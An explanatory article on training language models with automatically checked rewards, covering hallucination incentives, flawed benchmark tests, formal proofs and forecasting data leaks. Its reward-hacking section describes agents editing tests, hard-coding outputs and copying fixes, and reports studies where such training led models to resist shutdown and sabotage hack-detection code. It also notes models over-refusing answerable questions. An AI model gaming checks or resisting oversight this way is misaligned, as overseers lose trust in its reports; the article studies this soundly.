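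Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The nine included Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench, which tests fixing software bugs. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers on a ten-point scale, and its instructions suggest that admitting ignorance could score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

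Suppose two models can each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the other answers correctly. The first responds "I don't know" to the other 400 questions and scores 60%. The second guesses, gets about 40 more right and 360 wrong, and scores 64%. A developer choosing between them by accuracy would pick the second, despite its 360 false answers.

Giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else can discourage honesty during training. Suppose a policy attempts a question eight times, giving one right answer, one wrong answer and six replies of "I don't know". The mean reward is 0.125, so the right answer has an advantage of +0.875 and the other seven attempts have −0.125 each. The update makes both "I don't know" and the wrong answer less likely.

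### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for mistakes. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses k and "I don't know" earns 0, answering has an expected score of p − k(1 − p). This is positive only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, set k/(1 + k) equal to t, which gives

k = t / (1 − t)

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. A model that is 80% sure should answer, because it can expect 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = +0.2 points. One that is 70% sure can expect 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2, so it should say "I don't know". (The paper lists the penalty for this threshold as 2, but that would put the threshold at 67%.)

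| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score when 80% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 |

With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, the cautious model in the example still has 600 points, while the one that guesses has 640 − 3 × 360 = −440. In the group of eight attempts, the mean reward becomes −0.25, and the advantages are +1.25 for the right answer, −2.75 for the wrong one and +0.25 for each "I don't know", so training now makes "I don't know" more likely. If the model had given two right answers and no wrong ones, "I don't know" would have had an advantage of −0.25, so the penalty doesn't encourage a model to refuse questions it can answer.

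Some exams, including several national entrance exams in India, already deduct marks for mistakes. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in every question and using the rule in established benchmarks, because developers focus more on these than on special tests for hallucination. The same model could then do well at every threshold by becoming more cautious as the penalty rises.

The rule still depends on an accurate checker. The rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of right answers on MATH-500 would raise a stated threshold of 75% to an actual 84%, because it would penalize some right answers. The language model that judged the same problems rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. With that judge and a stated threshold of 50%, guessing would be worthwhile above about 33% confidence, because the chance of being marked right would then be 0.33 × 0.838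 + 0.67 × 0.336 ≈ 50%. Errors in the answer key would also distort the threshold.

### Does reinforcement learning stop models admitting ignorance?

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested this with mathematics problems that have no answer. They had a language model alter competition problems, for example by deleting the duration of a speech from a question about how many words the speech should contain. Every question included an instruction for the model being trained to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

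One study trained four small models by reinforcement learning. With ordinary problems only, "I don't know" never earned a reward, and the trained models refused between 0% and 16% of the questions in three sets of unanswerable ones. In some cases, training had reduced refusals by more than 80%. The study then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward.

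| Model | Unanswerable maths refused | Unanswerable factual questions refused | Accuracy on AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 57% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 57% → 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 15% → 12% |

In each pair, the first figure is for ordinary training and the second for training with the unanswerable problems. The change worked well for three of the four models. It lowered accuracy by up to 10 percentage points on the AMC, an American mathematics competition, though that test has only 40 questions, and by at most 5 points on four larger tests. Two of the researchers judged that only 87% of a sample of altered problems were really unanswerable, so some of the training data was faulty.

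A model that learns to recognize unanswerable questions, such as a problem with a missing number, might still invent answers to answerable questions it doesn't know, such as someone's birthday. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) defines "unknown" questions as those the model gets wrong before abstention training. After training, the model should decline these and still answer the rest correctly. Developers therefore need an answer key to find a model's unknown questions, and they have to repeat the work for each new model.

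Models can also fail by refusing too much. *Know Your Limits* reports that when developers adjusted all of the models' parameters to teach abstention, the models began to decline questions they could answer. Adjusting only a small set of added parameters reduced the problem. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a training method meant to make refusals more useful. A small model learns to decline and then say what information is missing or ask for it, so someone who left out the length of the speech would know what to add.

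### Factual questions and calibration

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares models on factual questions. To calculate calibration error, the researchers sorted answers by the model's confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, so 0 is perfect. They measured accuracy and calibration only on questions that all the models in a group attempted.

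| Group | Model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B | Original | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| | Trained to copy reasoning | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen 32B | Original | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| | Trained to copy reasoning | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
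| DeepSeek | V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| | R1, reinforcement learning | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

The models that had learned to reason attempted far more questions, but in the Qwen groups they weren't noticeably more accurate on the shared ones. All the models were badly calibrated. For example, the original 14B model's confidence averaged about 72% on questions it got right 12.5% of the time.

Reinforcement learning can't fully explain why the models abstained less, because most of the drop had already appeared in the Qwen models that were only trained to copy examples of reasoning. However, those examples came from DeepSeek-R1, so the Qwen models may have picked up a tendency to answer that R1 acquired through reinforcement learning. R1 was more accurate and better calibrated than V3, although its accuracy was modest on the questions that it attempted and V3 did not. Training on checkable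 rewards therefore seems to make models answer more often, but its effect on calibration varies.

R1 dates from January 2025, and newer models may make fewer mistakes. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) claims that GPT-5, which the company had released a month earlier, hallucinates significantly less, but acknowledges that ChatGPT still hallucinates. An error rate alone can mislead, because a model can lower it by answering fewer questions. A useful comparison needs the shares of right answers, wrong answers and refusals on the same test.

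### Rewarding honest confidence

A model could also state its confidence and earn a reward for getting it right, which avoids having to choose a threshold. Kalai and colleagues point to work by Damani and colleagues (2025) on training models to reason about their uncertainty. One suitable reward uses the Brier score, a long-established measure for weather forecasts:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time. If its stated confidence is 90%, the average penalty is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33, which leaves a reward of 0.27. If its stated confidence is 60%, the penalty is 0.24 and the reward is 0.36. In general, the expected reward is highest when q equals the true probability p of a right answer, where it equals p². The reward therefore favors both better answers and confidence that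 matches their accuracy.

This reward can make better use of an answer key than ordinary grading does, but it needs the same information, because somebody or something still has to determine c.

### Objections to the exam explanation

Kalai and colleagues prove one half of their account, the link between imitation and error, as a theorem, so the main objection is to its assumptions. The theorem treats facts such as birthdays as random and unrelated, but a model can often infer one fact from others. The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), similarly distinguishes one-off details, where errors are unavoidable, from recurring patterns such as grammar, where they are avoidable.

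The claim about benchmarks is an argument from incentives. The 2025 paper shows that popular benchmarks reward guessing, but it doesn't test whether models would hallucinate less if the benchmarks changed. Shi and colleagues' experiment offers some support, since changing the reward on a tenth of the problems had a large effect, but they changed the training rather than the benchmarks.

Some versions of the claim also go too far. The published summary of a talk by co-author Vempala (2025), also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, states that later training destroys calibration and that the penalty can eliminate hallucinations. DeepSeek-R1's improved calibration is evidence against the first statement. The penalty would not eliminate hallucinations because a model that is 80% sure should still answer when the threshold is 75%, and it will be wrong one time in five.

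A search engine can supply missing facts, but Kalai and colleagues note that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing whenever the search fails. They also acknowledge that their three categories (right, wrong and "I don't know") are too simple. A biography with one wrong date counts as an error, just like one that is entirely invented. A model may also misinterpret an ambiguous question and give a correct answer to something the user did not ask.

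The penalty is hardest to apply to disputed questions. If two lawyers disagree about who had right of way, a grader can't subtract three points for a wrong answer without first deciding which lawyer is right. Developers training a model on such questions have to either go back to asking people which answer they prefer or write down what a good answer should contain.

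## How trustworthy are the automatic checks in mathematics and programming?

Many of these disputes don't arise in mathematics and programming, so RLVR naturally started there. But some automatic checks are much stronger evidence of correctness than others, and even widely used ones contain many errors.

### From Tülu 3 to current training

The Allen Institute for AI introduced the term RLVR in Tülu 3 (2024). The developers first trained a language model on written examples and on comparisons between answers. In the last stage, a program rewarded the model when its answer to a maths problem matched the answer key, or when its response followed a checkable instruction, such as a length limit.

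In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, which relied far more on this kind of training. To train an experimental version, R1-Zero, the company skipped the written examples and mainly rewarded correct final answers and working code. The model learned to write out long chains of reasoning, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

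Developers have since made the rewards more varied. Tu and colleagues describe training recipes that separately reward correct answers, citations that support them, and declining to answer when appropriate. The recipes often introduce these rewards in stages. Some researchers also give extra reward for correct answers that the model was unlikely to produce, so that training doesn't just reinforce its usual approach.

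The tasks have become longer too. In July 2025, an OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing its proofs in ordinary language. Three former medallists graded the proofs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had doubted that anyone could train a model on such proofs, because "you can't hire enough humans to grade those". OpenAI kept the details of its training secret, so it's unclear how it got around this problem.

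Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches models new abilities. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, so training may mostly help it do in one attempt what it could already do in many. Tu and colleagues report that the advantage of trained models often shrinks when the original models get the same number of attempts, but they also cite a long training run that found solutions the original model didn't reach by repeated sampling. Even if training only improves the odds of success on a single attempt, that helps someone without a checker, who couldn't pick the right answer out of 64.

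### What a pass establishes

Matching the final answer is the weakest of the three common checks. For example, a student can "simplify" 16/64 by crossing out both sixes, which gives the right answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. A checker that compares only the final answer will give this full marks, and in training it would reinforce the method along with the answer.

Passing a test suite usually establishes more, because the code has to work on several inputs, though it may still fail on others. A function that classifies every year divisible by four as a leap year will pass tests for 2023, 2024 and 2025 but give the wrong answer for 2100.

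A machine-checked proof can cover every year, including those that were never tested. In the proof language Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. If the kernel accepts a proof that the function always agrees with a formal definition of leap years, the main remaining risk, apart from a bug in the kernel, is that the formal definition or statement doesn't match what its author meant.

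Goldbach's conjecture is the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone writes the formal version but forgets to require primes, Lean will accept a trivial proof, because every even number above 2 is 1 plus another number (10 = 1 + 9, for example). The proof is valid but proves the wrong statement, and Lean can't detect this because it receives only the formal version. A mathematician has to read that version and the definitions behind it, some of which are surprising. For example, under Lean's standard definition of subtraction for natural numbers, 3 − 5 equals 0.

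The proof also has to be complete. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing step and fill it in later. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results on long-standing open problems, each with a formal proof. Quartz (2026) reported that the proofs contained no such placeholders, so Lean had checked every step. Two months later, OpenAI published far more results, most without formal proofs.

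### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results had formal proofs in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*.

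OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. OpenAI revised 14 others. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, but other reports credit outside experts.

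Lean would have rejected a step with the wrong sign. But formalising only the two manuscripts that depended on the earlier result might not have revealed the mistake, because a formal proof can assume such a result without proving it.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of OpenAI's results to be correct or fixable. He is mainly concerned about the majority that have no formal proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts related to number theory, his field. He considered seven relevant and found only one with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the formally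 verified manuscripts first.

Formalising a proof takes extra work, though perhaps less than finding it. OpenAI said its model spent about 88 hours on its contested solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids, and another 17 on formalisation and verification. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* gives these figures and notes that mathematicians still have to assess a verified result's assumptions and significance. A valid proof can establish something already known or of little use.

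Without a formal proof, even a model's developer can be wrongly confident that an answer is correct. In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at ten research-level problems from a challenge called First Proof. After hearing from experts, it considered at least five of the attempts likely to be correct. However, Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that experts rejected one that OpenAI had been confident about.

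Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. If each family answers one problem, the model produced results for only about 9% of the 4,000. When most attempts fail, even a check that only occasionally accepts a wrong answer can leave many of them among the apparent successes.

### When wrong answers outnumber right ones

Let p be the share of attempts that are right, a the false-acceptance rate and b the false-rejection rate. Right attempts pass with probability 1 − b and wrong ones with probability a, so

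pass rate = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − b)p

Suppose a model solves 5% of a set of hard problems, and the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones. Right answers that pass make up 0.95 × 5% = 4.75% of all answers, and wrong answers that pass make up 0.10 × 95% = 9.5%. In total, 14.25% of answers pass, and only a third of those are correct.

| True success rate | Pass rate | Share of passes that are correct |
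|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.9% | 9% |
| 5% | 14.25% | 33% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 90% |
| 90% | 86.5% | 99% |

The same checker gives a success rate almost three times the true one on the hard problems and slightly below it on the easiest ones. When the true success rate is 5%, removing every false rejection would raise the share of passing answers that are correct only from 33% to 34%, while cutting false acceptances from 10% to 1% would raise it to 83%.

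Such a checker's errors do less harm in training than they do to a user who relies on a single passing answer, which has a two-in-three chance of being wrong. In training, random errors mainly slow learning, because correct attempts still earn more reward on average.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, tested ways to correct for these errors. One method subtracts *a* from every reward and divides the result by 1 − *a* − *b*. With the rates above, the reward is (1 − 0.10)/0.85 = 1.06 for a pass and (0 − 0.10)/0.85 = −0.12 for a failure. The average reward is then exactly 1 for right attempts and 0 for wrong ones, as with a perfect checker.

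GRPO's usual normalization would undo this correction, because subtracting the group's mean removes the shift and dividing by the standard deviation removes the change of scale. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values directly in the update.

Their other method needs only the false-rejection rate, b, which is 0.05 here. It gives each pass a weight of b (+0.05) and each failure a weight of b − 1 (−0.95). These weights average zero for right attempts (0.95 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.95) and −0.85 for wrong ones. The policy improves because training makes wrong attempts less likely, which leaves more probability for right ones. To estimate b during training, the researchers had a small language model recheck a random sample of rejected answers.

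Models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters were trained and then tested on six sets of maths problems. Both corrections worked better than uncorrected training and nearly as well as training with error-free rewards. The correction that needs only b was more stable when errors were common.

The corrections are derived by assuming that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing, which is often untrue of real checkers. Cai and colleagues cite research in which language models judging answers accepted 35% to 66.8% of wrong ones that opened with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step. The corrections also worked in tests with less regular errors, but adjusting for an average error rate doesn't stop the model being trained from learning to use such a phrase.

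A checker with fixed rules ignores such phrases but can be too strict. In another study that Cai and colleagues cite, over 38% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected were right. The false-rejection rate b is instead the share of right answers that the checker rejects. If the model was right 80% of the time and the checker never accepted a wrong answer, b would be about 15%.

### Faulty tests in SWE-bench

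Test suites can also be too strict or too lenient, as OpenAI found when it audited two widely used coding benchmarks. SWE-bench uses real bug reports from 12 Python projects. A model receives the report and the code from before the human fix, but not the tests. Its change must pass tests that the old code failed, and must not break anything that worked before.

In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of those 500 that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description for 59.4% of the 138 problems.

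In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one test imported a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a model that solved the problem with a differently named function would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the problem description didn't mention. One human fix had dealt with three bugs, and the tests checked all three, although the description covered only one. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

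The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones that a model often failed. That percentage comes to 82 problems, or 16% of the 500 in the benchmark, and the unaudited problems may include more. Epoch AI's estimate is lower, at 5% to 10%.

Some models passed the faulty tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of these tasks, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't mention. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI examined three models for such memories, including ones from Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the human fix or the exact problem text for some tasks. For these tasks, a pass may show only that the model had seen the solution.

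OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of its 731 public tasks were broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher had identified 200 broken tasks, while human engineers counted 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit that classed 15% to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable, a narrower category than broken.

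If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed only the sound ones could score at most 70%. Frontier models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and a score of 80.3% requires passing at least a third of the broken tasks too. Some of these have tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix, which the engineers considered the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. A model may be able to pass others only if it guesses an unstated requirement or has seen the official solution.

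OpenAI says that AI has made such flaws easier to find, as it did with the errors in FrontierMath. But checking still takes a lot of human work, since the second audit needed five engineers for each suspicious task.

### Code that passes but nobody would accept

Even a fair test suite checks only part of what programmers want from code. They also have to read it, maintain it and fit it into the rest of the project. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has compared test results with human judgements in two studies.

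In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an AI agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed all the human programmers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its solutions, including four that had passed, and judged none ready to use. All four passing solutions lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't do what the task required.

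The reviewers estimated that fixing a passing solution would take 26 minutes on average. The original programmers had needed about 1.3 hours per task, so the agent could still have saved time, although METR calls its estimates very rough.

The second study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), was larger and used better-qualified judges. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes from five models and 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, which shows how much such decisions vary.

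METR allowed for this by dividing every acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score would be 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores were still 24 percentage points lower on average than their test results, and maintainers would have turned down about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some rejections were over style, but others were for serious faults, such as breaking other code or not fixing the reported bug.

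METR doesn't conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review, and better instructions might have solved many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so current models may do better.

The maintainers also looked at failed changes for 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected an acceptable change. OpenAI's audit found unfair tests more often, but OpenAI deliberately chose problems that a model often failed, where unfair tests are more likely. METR's sample was small and came from only three projects.

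### Reward hacking in code

A coding agent can sometimes pass the tests without doing the task. For example, it may change the tests, stop the program before they can report a failure, or write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. It may also copy a solution it finds from somebody else.

Hiding the tests prevents only some of this. In METR's 2025 study, the agent couldn't see the tests, but in several attempts it found the human programmer's solution on the code-sharing site GitHub. METR excluded these attempts from its results. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning also detected many cases of cheating in METR's evaluation of the model before its release.

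The software company Cursor measured how often agents looked up solutions to SWE-bench Pro tasks. According to Hyrax's company blog (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix from the project's history or the web in 63% of its successful attempts. When Cursor blocked access to both, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

The score fell less than one might expect from the 63% figure. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but the model lost only 14 points without them. It could apparently have solved roughly three-quarters of those tasks itself and took the easier route. A programmer at work might reasonably do the same, but in training a copied fix receives the same reward as an original one, so the policy learns to search for solutions even where it could have learned to debug.

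Two experiments from 2025 suggest that learning to cheat can affect behaviour outside programming. In one of them, *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained models on about a thousand examples of gaming the evaluation in harmless tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. After this training, GPT-4.1 gave some harmful answers to unrelated questions and tried to avoid being shut down in test scenarios. However, the models learned the tricks by copying examples rather than discovering them through reinforcement learning.

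In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then used reinforcement learning to train it on real coding tasks where those methods worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other tests. When the researchers asked it to help write software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

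Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely stopped this spread, although the model kept cheating. The researchers think the model otherwise learns to associate cheating with other bad behaviour. The experiment can't show how often this happens in ordinary training, because the team supplied the cheating methods and chose tasks it knew were vulnerable.

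## What does checked training data cost in other domains?

When a coding test turns out to be faulty, someone can fix it and rerun every attempt the same day. This is rarely possible in other domains. A forecaster has to wait for the event, a chemist has to run another experiment, and a doctor may never find out whether a different treatment would have worked better. Delays and errors can limit the supply of good training data as much as high prices can.

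### Forecasting: free answers that arrive late

Checking a forecast costs almost nothing once the event has happened, but the wait can last weeks or months. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes an agent trained on questions about current events that are still open. The agent receives its reward once the outcomes are known, and its forecasts improved over eight days of training.

Most developers use old questions instead. A language model knows little about events after its training data ends, so last spring's election can still be a real forecasting question for it. Its developers already know who won and can score each attempt immediately. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) collected 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events. They picked a forecast date for each question and gave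 the model earlier news headlines.

Prediction markets supply relatively few questions. Random guessing gets half of the yes-or-no ones right, so training often rewards bad reasoning. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into 745,000 questions with short answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. Only 52,183 (7%) survived the filtering.

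Another way to get more data is to ask about the same event several times. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search for news and forecast each event's outcome on several dates beforehand. This turned 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasting tasks. The model beat one trained on a single date per event, and the difference was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead.

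### Scoring a forecast

One outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast was good. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a court will blame the first driver for a collision. If the court blames the second driver, 70% may still have been a good estimate.

The Brier score, which can reward a model for honest confidence in its answers, also works for forecasts. For a yes-or-no question it is (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the court blames the first driver and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 70%, the average is

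0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

Forecasts of 90% and 50% would both average 0.25, so the honest forecast gets the best average score. A rule with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*.

The 90% forecast still beats the 70% one whenever the court blames the first driver, which happens seven times in ten. Overconfidence is a bad strategy only because the penalty in the other three cases is larger, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes this difference in size. Suppose four of eight attempts say 70% and four say 90%, and the reward is the negative Brier score. The 90% attempts have an advantage of +0.04 if the court blames the first driver and −0.16 if it doesn't. Their average advantage is 0.7 × 0.04 − 0.3 × 0.16 = −0.02, so training discourages them. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the two advantages to +1 and −1. The average becomes +0.4, so training encourages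 overconfidence.

Turtel and colleagues found that 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90% with the division, compared with 7.9% without it. One response gave a probability of exactly zero that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference. Removing the division caused some answers to mix Chinese with English or turn into gibberish, so the researchers added penalties for both. Ye and colleagues also found that the division made probabilities worse, though it hardly affected how often the model gave the correct outcome the highest probability.

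A proper score can also lead a model to avoid answering hard questions. Chandak and colleagues used a version that gives a correct answer only 0.19 points at 10% confidence and 1 point at full confidence. Their model learned to answer "Unknown" about 40% of the time. When they added a full point for any correct answer, that share fell to about 4%, and accuracy improved.

### How later information leaks in

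Training on old questions works only if the model has no access to the outcomes. The simplest way for outcomes to leak is through the model's training data. If that data runs into 2024, the model may recall whether a country entered a recession in 2023 rather than predict it. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) explains that a test on past events then understates the model's error on future ones.

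Search engines are another source of leaks, even when they filter results by date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google's filter on 393 resolved questions. For 71% of them, at least one page contained important information from after the cutoff, and for 41% a page directly revealed the answer. Leaks occur when websites update old pages or add links to newer stories. A model that forecast from leak-free pages had a Brier score of 0.24, hardly better than answering 50% every time. With pages that strongly hinted at the answer or revealed it, its score improved to 0.10.

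*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that the choice of questions can also give away answers. Suppose someone collecting resolved questions in 2026 finds "Will this carmaker recall its vans before 2030?" The question could have resolved by then only if the recall happened, so the answer must be yes. To avoid this, Turtel and colleagues tested their model only on questions originally due to close by the time they built the test. They also trained on each question only once, because on a second pass the model began to memorise the outcomes.

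Even the wording of a forecasting question can contain the answer. This was true of over 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues initially selected, although they had told the question-writing model to avoid it. Training on questions with these leaks made the forecasting model worse, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. The team rewrote or removed the faulty questions and took all background news from fixed monthly archives, which can't change after the event.

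### Forecasting results in 2025 and 2026

Training on resolved questions has improved several models. The table includes a self-reported result from Mantic, a forecasting start-up, published in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*.

| Source | Measure | Before | After | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | Brier score, yes-or-no questions | 0.215 | 0.190 | OpenAI's o1: 0.202; Polymarket prices: 0.151 |
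| Thinking Machines (Mantic) | Metaculus baseline score, higher is better | 38.6 | 45.8 | Always answering 50%: 0 |
| Ye and colleagues | Brier score, summed over all possible outcomes | 0.731 | 0.626 | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.624; equal probabilities: 0.771 |

The two Brier scores aren't comparable because the second version adds up the errors for every outcome and can reach 2. Ye and colleagues gave different models the same articles to test where their improvement came from. Most of it came from turning evidence into better probabilities, and a smaller part came from finding better articles.

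AI forecasters have caught up with people on some tests. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting tournaments, said that its professional forecasters were still ahead. By July, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* claimed that the best models had probably matched "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the models were compared with human scores from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment's business depends on superforecasters, but the objection is reasonable. In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

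It's unclear how much of this success comes from training on resolved questions. Mantic wrote in March that the best tournament systems so far had combined general-purpose models with tools for finding relevant information and, as far as it knew, had no special training in forecasting.

These tests also leave out many questions that matter for decisions. A government may want to know how a new law would affect crime, but if the law doesn't pass, nobody can check the forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions about a year ago, and that researchers are preparing a new test.

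### Experimental science

Protein structure was an unusually good problem for machine learning because biologists had already measured many of the answers. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Since 1971, researchers have deposited measured shapes in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which held roughly 170,000 structures when DeepMind trained its prediction system AlphaFold 2. A program can compare a predicted shape with a measured one almost instantly because researchers have already done the experiment. A regular competition called CASP also tests predictions against newly measured, unpublished structures, which prevents the kind of leak that affects forecasting. Measured structures are a weaker check for flexible proteins, which have no single stable shape to record.

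Most laboratory problems have no such archive. If a system proposes a new battery material, someone has to make and measure it, and they learn little from the result about the next proposal. A robot that tested one material an hour would need 114 years for a million attempts, whereas Gigaflow simulates 42 years of driving in an hour. A good material can also perform badly because the sample is contaminated, so it may take several experiments to judge a material reliably.

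Scientific software can check part of the work more cheaply. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses existing programs, such as simulators and tools for analysing molecules, as answer keys. An AI agent sees some of a program's inputs and outputs and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. For example, it might see a design for a gear with six teeth, then have to write a program that can produce one with eighteen. The checker runs both programs on hidden inputs and compares the results, ignoring harmless differences in format.

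The team made 3,000 tasks from 500 of these programs without writing a separate solution for each. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max solved 22.8% of them in the first round. The team then trained a smaller model to copy successful attempts, and its score on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, rose from 47.9% to 53.6%. But the checker only compares the agent's program with existing software, so if a simulator gets the strength of a material wrong, the agent has to reproduce the mistake to pass.

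### Medicine and law

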